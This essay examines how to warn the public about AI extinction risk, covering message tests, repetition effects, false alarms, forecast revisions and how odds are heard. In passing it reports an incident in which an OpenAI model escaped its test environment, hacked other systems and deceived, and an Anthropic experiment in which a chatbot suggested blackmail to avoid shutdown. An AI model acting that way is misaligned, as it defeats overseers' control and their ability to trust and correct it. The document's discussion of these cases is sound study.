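The team wrote the messages itself and had already argued for warning about nearer harms. Its members work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, and people with that background may tend to think a cause needs better marketing. But they also want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. In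 a fairer test, Soares would write the extinction messages and Seismic would write the ones about jobs.

The result is not evidence of fatigue, because the researchers didn't compare people who had heard many extinction warnings with people who had heard none.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues blame people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of any personal link to the danger. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that such theories apply to AI warnings.

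The argument about death comes from terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their worldview. Psychologists have tested it hundreds of times, often by asking some people to write about their own death and others about something merely unpleasant, such as dental pain.

Many of the results have failed to replicate. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants tried to repeat a classic 1994 experiment and failed under every condition they tested. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed replications, and Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) report more in *Not so terrifying after all?*.

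The theory may still be partly right. In *Registered Replication Report* (2025), Rife, Lambert and colleagues worked with 22 laboratories and more than 3,400 people, and confirmed that people who write about death are then more likely to think of it, for example by completing COFF_ _ as "coffin". They didn't test whether people then became defensive. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of at least 643 studies, finds signs of a real effect in some of them, but warns that most were too small and that many individual results may be spurious. It recommends that future studies assume a correlation of only 0.18, which takes about 240 people to detect. According to Rife and colleagues, the first test of the theory had 32.

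Even if the theory is sound, it explains the ranking poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. Messages about children did better too, and that subject led people in the focus groups to bring up two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots.

The evidence is firmer that people underestimate exponential growth, even when they are highly educated and know about the bias. If an AI ability doubles every six months, it will be 256 times greater after four years, but someone who assumes it grows by the same amount every six months will expect it to be only nine times greater. This bias could make a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 sound absurd. But it should also make forecasts of mass unemployment sound less plausible, since they depend on much of the same progress, yet jobs came top.

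The lack of personal reference sounds like a more promising explanation, because most adults have had a job and nobody has lived through an extinction. But the research behind it is largely about memory, and shows that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. The people most engaged by messages about jobs and children were 65 or older and had adult children, so many of them must have retired. People without children still ranked the messages about children second.

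Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, asked participants how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. It found that 43% were more concerned about society and only 2.4% about themselves. People can evidently worry about a danger without expecting it to affect them personally, although they may be slower to act.

A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is less likely than other dangers from AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that Americans rated catastrophic dangers from AI as clearly less likely than present ones such as bias and misinformation. Competing priorities probably matter too. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of people agreed with the *Statement on AI Risk* and 26% disagreed.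 Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems were more important, which was the most common reason.

Trippenbach and colleagues credit the 1983 television film *The Day After* with changing opinion on nuclear weapons. This seems to count against the idea that people can't engage with an unfamiliar catastrophe, but their answer is that the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people remembered cities burning in the Second World War. No AI disaster has compared with Hiroshima, but by the summer of 2026 campaigners could point to a smaller incident.

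### A real incident and an invented victim

Engagious, a company that tests political messages, held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each line. In the first script, the reason given to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

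Between the rounds, details emerged of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the company leaders' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. This fits the view of The Argument's pollsters that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, except that here a story about someone else was enough.

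The incident seems to have made a difference, but it's impossible to tell how much from the focus groups. Engagious doesn't report any scores, how many people took part or who paid for the work. It also changed other parts of the script. The second version admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions and sit through a long script that few would finish at home.

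Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving to the incident, then possible catastrophes, then specific rules. This is close to a compromise between Seismic and Soares, because listeners hear about the nearer harms first but still hear about the threat to humanity.

Whether a campaign needs to mention extinction depends on what it asks for. In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for incident reports or an emergency off switch could probably leave extinction out. A campaign for a treaty banning superintelligence would have to include it, because such a drastic remedy would seem out of proportion to a danger like lost jobs, the reverse of the mismatch Soares warned about.

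A frightened audience may also read too much into an incident. A model's escape from a test shows that a company can temporarily lose control of its system, but not that a later system would want to kill anyone or be able to. Sceptics can easily point this out if a warning doesn't explain how one could lead to the other.

Stories about individual victims can also make a danger feel more real. In one experiment, 1,794 people in America, Britain and Australia each read a short passage about facial recognition errors, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some read about one victim, while others read statistics about the same problem. Both raised concern, but the stories about one victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

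The most compelling story in the experiment was about someone poisoned by a nerve agent that AI had designed, and it was the only story set in the future. Although extinction has no victims yet, a campaigner could therefore write about one family in an imagined catastrophe, as long as she makes clear that the family is fictional. However, the experiment measured concern straight after reading, and none of the stories involved extinction.

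People can also exaggerate when they try to make a warning vivid. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told the Inquirer about one that flopped at first. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", citing a detail from deep inside the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Some viewers may take the next warning less seriously if they learn that the experiment was a simulation in which nobody was in danger.

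### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Like Lennard, *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, called stories about extinction "fearmongering narratives". If they are right, a campaign that leads with extinction does harm even when it succeeds in getting attention.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in America and Britain in 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic dangers, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

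People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently become less concerned about present harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too.

One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

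The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or deepfakes. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, because a reader can rate every danger as serious, while institutions with limited space and time have to choose. The evidence from governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the *Statement on AI Risk*, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the British government's summit at Bletchley Park a few days later, three of the four discussions of risks dealt with subjects related to extinction.

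### Experts and objections

Campaigners often cite famous scientists who share their fears, and Soares recommends doing so when someone is dismissive. But AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found little support for this approach. In four small polls, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out humanity or strip it of most of its power, then read one argument and estimated again. Of the ten real arguments, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. The most successful ones described ordinary human processes getting out of control.

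A reader of the results suggested that some participants may have lowered their estimates to match the experts'. The experts' argument included a 5% chance of extinction, while the median participant started at 11%. If so, the lower estimates would be a sign that these participants trusted the experts.

The polls also included a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. This is also a problem for Trippenbach and colleagues' test, because it relied on people's judgements of which messages were compelling.

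Counterarguments had a larger effect. In the first poll, which listed objections under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If the argument and objections had no overall effect, a split at least that uneven among the 28 who changed their estimates would happen by chance about once in 80 polls. In the main poll, which left out the objections, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by 1.3 percentage points. AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy". It didn't assign the objections at random, so other differences between the polls could have contributed to the gap in results.

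It is probably better for a warning about AI to include the strongest objection and answer it than to leave the objections out, because any politician who reads the warning will soon hear them from the industry. AI Impacts did not test this approach.

### Insiders and the suspicion of marketing

People who work at AI companies know the technology best, and they also profit when others think it is powerful. Jacob Coxon insisted in his resignation post that the researchers' fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026) replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic are considering share offerings that could value them at a trillion dollars, and investors may well assume that a machine able to end civilisation can also do routine office work.

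Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that safety advocates are not raising the alarm as a way to help AI companies. He added that many of them are at risk of being too cosy with those companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. Kokotajlo is responding to doubts about the advocates' motives, but Serazio's argument is about the effect of a warning, whatever the motive.

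Serazio, who studies media and culture at Boston College, offers no evidence that extinction warnings attract customers or investors. The warnings could just as easily attract regulators. The suspicion also seems to be a minority view, judging by the POLITICO poll. Engagious doesn't say why the company leaders failed to convince conservatives, who may have found the danger implausible whoever described it.

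A warning is harder to dismiss as advertising when the speaker loses something by giving it. A chief executive who calls for caution while raising billions of dollars is easy to suspect of advertising. A researcher who resigns is more credible, though she may still own shares in the company and should say so if she does. A university scientist with no stake in any company has fewer conflicts of interest to explain, but also knows less about what happens inside one.

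Measuring the speaker's effect would require keeping the warning the same and changing only the speaker, which neither Engagious nor AI Impacts did. A campaign could show the same 150 words to four randomly assigned groups, attributed to a chief executive in one group, a researcher who has resigned in another, a university scientist in the third and no one in the fourth. It could then ask people how likely the danger seems and what the speaker stands to gain, and count how many use a link to write to their representative. By the formula given earlier, detecting a small difference in belief between two of the groups would take about 1,570 people across all four. The campaign would also need enough conservatives to analyse separately, since they were the ones who resisted the company leaders.

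Some campaigns already use a different kind of speaker. ControlAI is a British non-profit that campaigns on extinction. The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to the Inquirer, while one video it paid an established creator to make with it got 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, the science series of the YouTube star Hank Green, who told the newspaper, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". Owen, who laughed at the scientist on the radio, might listen longer to a host who shares his doubts, if he doesn't feel tricked when he finds out who paid.

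## How often to warn, and whether to give odds and dates

Campaigners with a good message and a trusted speaker still have to decide how often to repeat the warning. In a classic 1979 study, the American psychologists Cacioppo and Petty played students a recorded argument up to five times in a row. Agreement rose with the first few repetitions and then fell.

*What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a research summary, describes the second of two experiments. In it, 193 students heard an argument for spending more on universities one, three or five times. Some heard that tuition would stay the same, and others heard that it would rise by $70 a quarter. The students rated how much they agreed, then had three minutes to write down everything they had thought while listening.

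Students agreed most after hearing the argument three times, even in the version with higher fees. Counterarguments became rarer at first and then more common, while unrelated thoughts kept increasing. How much of the argument students could recall was unrelated to whether they agreed. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that moderate repetition gives people time to see the merits of a case, but that with further repetition they get bored or feel pushed and start looking for faults.

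Few people hear the same recording about AI extinction five times in one sitting, so the number three doesn't apply to warnings spread across months. Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, found that repetition made people examine a message more closely if the subject mattered to them, and less closely if it didn't. Repeating a weak argument about AI may therefore make it less convincing to people who care about the subject, but not to people who don't.

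Advertising research suggests a higher limit. Schmidt and Eisend (2015), in *Advertising Repetition*, pooled experiments and found that people liked an advertisement most after about ten exposures. Recall rose steadily and did not level off before the eighth. The trade publication WARC describes a later study in which people tolerated more than ten. Its researchers think this is partly because people now see so much media. But advertisements for ordinary products don't usually frighten people or ask them to write to a politician, so ten is a poor target for extinction warnings.

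### Six hundred warnings a month

Smokers see the same warnings far more often than that. A pack-a-day smoker could see the warning on the packet 600 times a month, according to *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers*. That comes to about 65,000 times over nine years.

*Changes in effectiveness of cigarette health warnings over time* (Hitchman, Driezen and colleagues, 2013) draws on eight rounds of surveys from 2002 to 2011, covering 5,309 smokers in Canada and 6,412 in the United States. Canada had introduced large pictorial warnings about a year before the surveys began, while the small, text-only American warnings had already been on packs for 17 years. Both became less effective over the period. The Canadian warnings declined more, probably because they had started out new, but they remained more effective throughout. A declining response to a striking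 warning therefore doesn't show that a milder one would have worked better.

Changing the design of warnings doesn't seem to stop them from losing their effect. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* (Pang, Saleme and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 studies that followed warnings over time. The warnings made people see smoking as more harmful and increased their intentions to quit, but they became less effective over time whatever their format.

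A repeated warning can still change behaviour even as people pay less attention to it. *Over time impacts of pictorial health warning labels* found that smokers paid less attention to new warnings over the first two years, but thought more about the harms and more often decided against a cigarette because of the warnings. Some may have stopped looking at the picture because they already knew what it showed.

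The World Health Organization's guidelines advise countries to change their cigarette warnings periodically, but alternating between familiar ones may not be enough to keep them effective. *Longer term impact of cigarette package warnings in Australia* (Li, Borland and colleagues, 2015) compared three countries for up to five years and found that two rotating sets of warnings lost about as much of their effect as a single set.

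New warnings can work better than old ones. *The Response of Smokers to Health Warnings on Packs* reports that 9.4% of British smokers had skipped a cigarette because of the warnings before the country introduced new ones. The share rose to 11.7% soon afterwards and was still 10.9% about two years later. Britain removed branding from packs at the same time, so the new warnings may not have caused all of the increase.

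An AI campaign is unlikely to gain much by rewording the same warning every month. A new incident or research result gives people who have heard the argument a reason to listen again. When there is nothing new to report, it makes more sense to take the existing warning to new people. Monthly emails to the same list keep reaching supporters who have already written to their MP, but miss people who have never heard that AI could cause extinction.

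### An evening at Harvard

One small study shows how differently newcomers and experts can respond to the same warning. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the table shows who moved to a higher or lower range.

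| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing. Among the 15 newcomers, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. If the event had been as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it, all nine would have moved up about once in 512 tries. Two experts (20%) lowered their estimates, which is too few to show anything.

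The people in the table who had heard the most may have changed their estimates the least because they had already taken the arguments into account, rather than because of fatigue. The experts also chose to spend an evening on the subject, which people who were tired of it would be unlikely to do. Kestin and Soares didn't ask how tired anyone was, though a few items from the message fatigue scale would have helped.

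People at every level of familiarity started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to move up as everyone else. Some small changes may not show up, though, because a person who went from 42% to 58% would have ticked the same box both times.

The audience was also very unusual. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the *Statement on AI Risk*, and the audience's median estimate was already in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who thought the title absurd probably didn't attend. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. There was no control group and no later survey to show whether the changes lasted.

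Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had a stake in the result. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher estimates after a talk that argued for them, though the survey was anonymous. The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can raise interested newcomers' estimates, but weak evidence about anyone else.

### False alarms

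People can also start to ignore a repeated warning because nothing happens. Tornado warnings are useful for studying this cry-wolf effect because about three quarters of American ones are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

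*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms led people to ignore warnings, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether its residents said they took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they protected themselves.

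Deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers about sheltering. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways their data didn't capture. Both results could be right if false alarms delay people by a few minutes that they don't remember or report.

A warning that AI could kill everyone some day can become a false alarm only if the speaker gives a date and it passes without the catastrophe. A tornado warning expires within the hour, so everyone can soon see whether it was wrong, and forecasters face another test with the next storm.

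After a 2018 United Nations report on warming of 1.5°C, many climate campaigners began to say that the world had 12 years left. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that scientists should openly challenge such deadlines. Each fraction of a degree of warming does more damage, and nothing special happens when the 12 years end. If the date passes without a visible collapse, the public may decide that the scientists raised a false alarm.

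Extinction from AI might happen suddenly, so a deadline for it isn't wrong in the same way, but nobody knows the date. A campaigner who wants to convey urgency can often use the date of a decision instead. In the earlier example, MPs would vote on the treaty on 12 March whether superintelligence was two years away or 20.

### What three quiet years should do to belief

How much should a listener's belief fall if a warner predicts disaster and nothing happens? Suppose she starts at even odds between two possibilities, that the warner's claim is right and that there is no risk at all. Let S be the chance of a quiet period if the claim is right. If there is no risk, the period is certain to be quiet. Afterwards, her belief in the claim should be

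S ÷ (S + 1)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning is right and a 50% chance that there is no risk. If the warning gives a constant risk of 10% per decade, the chance of surviving three years is 0.9 to the power 0.3, or about 97%. After three years without a catastrophe, her belief in the warning falls only from 50% to 49%. If the warning had given a 60% chance of catastrophe within three years, the chance of surviving them would be 40%, and her belief would fall to 29%.

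| The claim | Chance of three quiet years if it is right | Belief in it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per decade | 97% | 49% |
| 50% within three years | 50% | 33% |
| 60% within three years | 40% | 29% |
| 90% within three years | 10% | 9% |

A critic could also fairly complain that waiting is almost useless as a test of the cautious claim. At a risk of 10% per decade, it would take about 87 years without a catastrophe to bring belief in the claim down to 29%.

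The calculation assumes that either the claim is right or there is no risk. If the alternative were a small risk, quiet years would count less against the claim. The calculation also assumes that the warning changed nothing, although a government that acted on it might have prevented the disaster. Finally, it treats the listener's survival as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute for extinction because nobody would be left to observe the other outcome.

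This also holds only if she has learned nothing else in the meantime. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control during the three years, and she thinks such an escape is three times as likely if the 60% claim is right. Her belief would then end up at 55%, higher than where it began.

The most important assumption for AI is that the danger was present throughout. Many people who warn of extinction expect it only after someone builds superintelligence. Quiet years before then provide almost no evidence about whether superintelligence would be deadly, though they do count against anyone who said it would have arrived by now.

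None of this shows how people respond. Someone who has half-listened to warnings since 2023 may not remember which speaker said "within three years" and which said "this century". If three years pass without a catastrophe, she may lose as much trust in the careful speaker as in the one who set the short deadline.

### A forecast that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known dated forecast in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

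The year in the title was the one they thought most likely, known as the mode. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027 and 10% to each of the eight years after it. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030, and a newspaper could put either year in a headline.

The details were even less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, says the team chose what seemed most likely on the main points and then had to fill in specifics they knew were improbable. He recalls putting the chance of AIs developing the particular goals they have in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%. A detailed scenario is therefore almost sure to be wrong somewhere, even if its main claim is right.

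AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence will arrive, which they define as AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
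| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Over those nine months Kokotajlo's median moved two to three years later. The press made the change look bigger; according to the group, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new median and implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

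In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later revised this to about 75%.

The forecasts then moved earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group shortened its forecasts slightly again.

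The sharp change came on 10 November, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

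Someone who read only the headlines would have seen the forecast date move from 2027 to about 2030 and back to 2027. She might conclude that the forecasters are making the dates up, or that they don't know, which is close to what they say themselves.

### How people received the changes

No poll or experiment measured how the revisions affected public trust, so the evidence comes from individual reactions. In January, some journalists treated the later date as extra time rather than a failed prediction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* did so, but also reported the worry that dramatic timelines make people fatalistic or encourage a reckless race. Officials were still interested in Kokotajlo after the delay, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project. His testimony doesn't show that the senators believed the forecast,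 and it came in the same month as Coxon's resignation post.

Wennerberg, writing the day after the November update, was bothered by its tone. The update described the consequences of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as an extremely bad position to be in. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responded with a long post that put a 20% chance on AI disrupting normal life within a year, possibly by killing or enslaving people. Wennerberg thinks most people who believed this would be frantic, and finds it strange to respond with charts and careful qualifiers. In this view, the qualifiers that make a forecast more accurate can also make the forecaster look insincere.

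The record of AI forecasts supports critics less than the January headlines suggest. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. It found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events), the general public and AI experts had mostly expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results show that a missed date need not mean the warner was wrong about the direction, but they don't show that extinction is likely, because the forecasts were about what AI could do.

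Anyone who revises a forecast can make misreporting harder by publishing the old and new figures side by side, for the same milestone and statistic, with the reason for the change. A campaign could also test whether revisions reduce trust by randomly assigning people to see either the November forecast alone or the full history of revisions, then asking how much they believe the November forecast.

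When a forecast gives a date but no probability, listeners can't tell how much a miss should lower their belief. Anthropic has predicted that very powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that it isn't clear how likely the company thinks this is. By the formula above, a miss would lower a listener's belief from 50% to 44% if Anthropic meant a 20% chance, and to 17% if it meant 80%. Without a stated probability, critics can assume Anthropic meant the higher number, while defenders can assume it meant the lower one.

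### How people hear 10%

Since 2023, well-known people in AI have estimated how likely disaster is. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". People in the field call such an estimate p(doom).

According to Axios, the September warnings sounded so different outside the laboratories because researchers can use 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, while other people hear it as a safety rating. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't know how to fix it.

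The comparison is fair about how much risk people accept, but the two kinds of number are produced differently. An airline can count crashes per million flights, but human extinction has no past cases to count, so a researcher's 10% summarises a judgement about arguments, and a colleague with the same information may say 1% or 50%. A listener who takes the figure for a measurement will think it is more precise than it is. One who learns that it is a judgement may dismiss it as a guess, although people regularly act on judgements about unprecedented dangers, as when a government worries about invasion by a neighbour that has never invaded before.

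The same number can also refer to different events. Hinton's estimate is about extinction, while Amodei's could include outcomes that most people survive. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade, but others give no period. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the 2023 question, the median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Campaigners could honestly quote either, but sceptics will notice if they always quote the mean.

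Leaving the odds out avoids these problems but creates another. "AI could kill everyone" is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion, so Owen, who laughed at the scientist on the radio, has no reason to think the speaker means a serious risk. A speaker who puts the chance at 10% is also committed to the view that humanity will probably survive, and saying so plainly will make them harder to accuse of crying wolf in 2036.

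A usable version might be: "I think there is about a one-in-ten chance that AI kills most people by 2036 if companies carry on as they are. That is my judgement, and some colleagues I respect would say 1% or 50%. I wouldn't board a plane with those odds." The speaker names the event, the period and the condition, then tells Owen in the last sentence how they feel about the number, which Wennerberg found missing.
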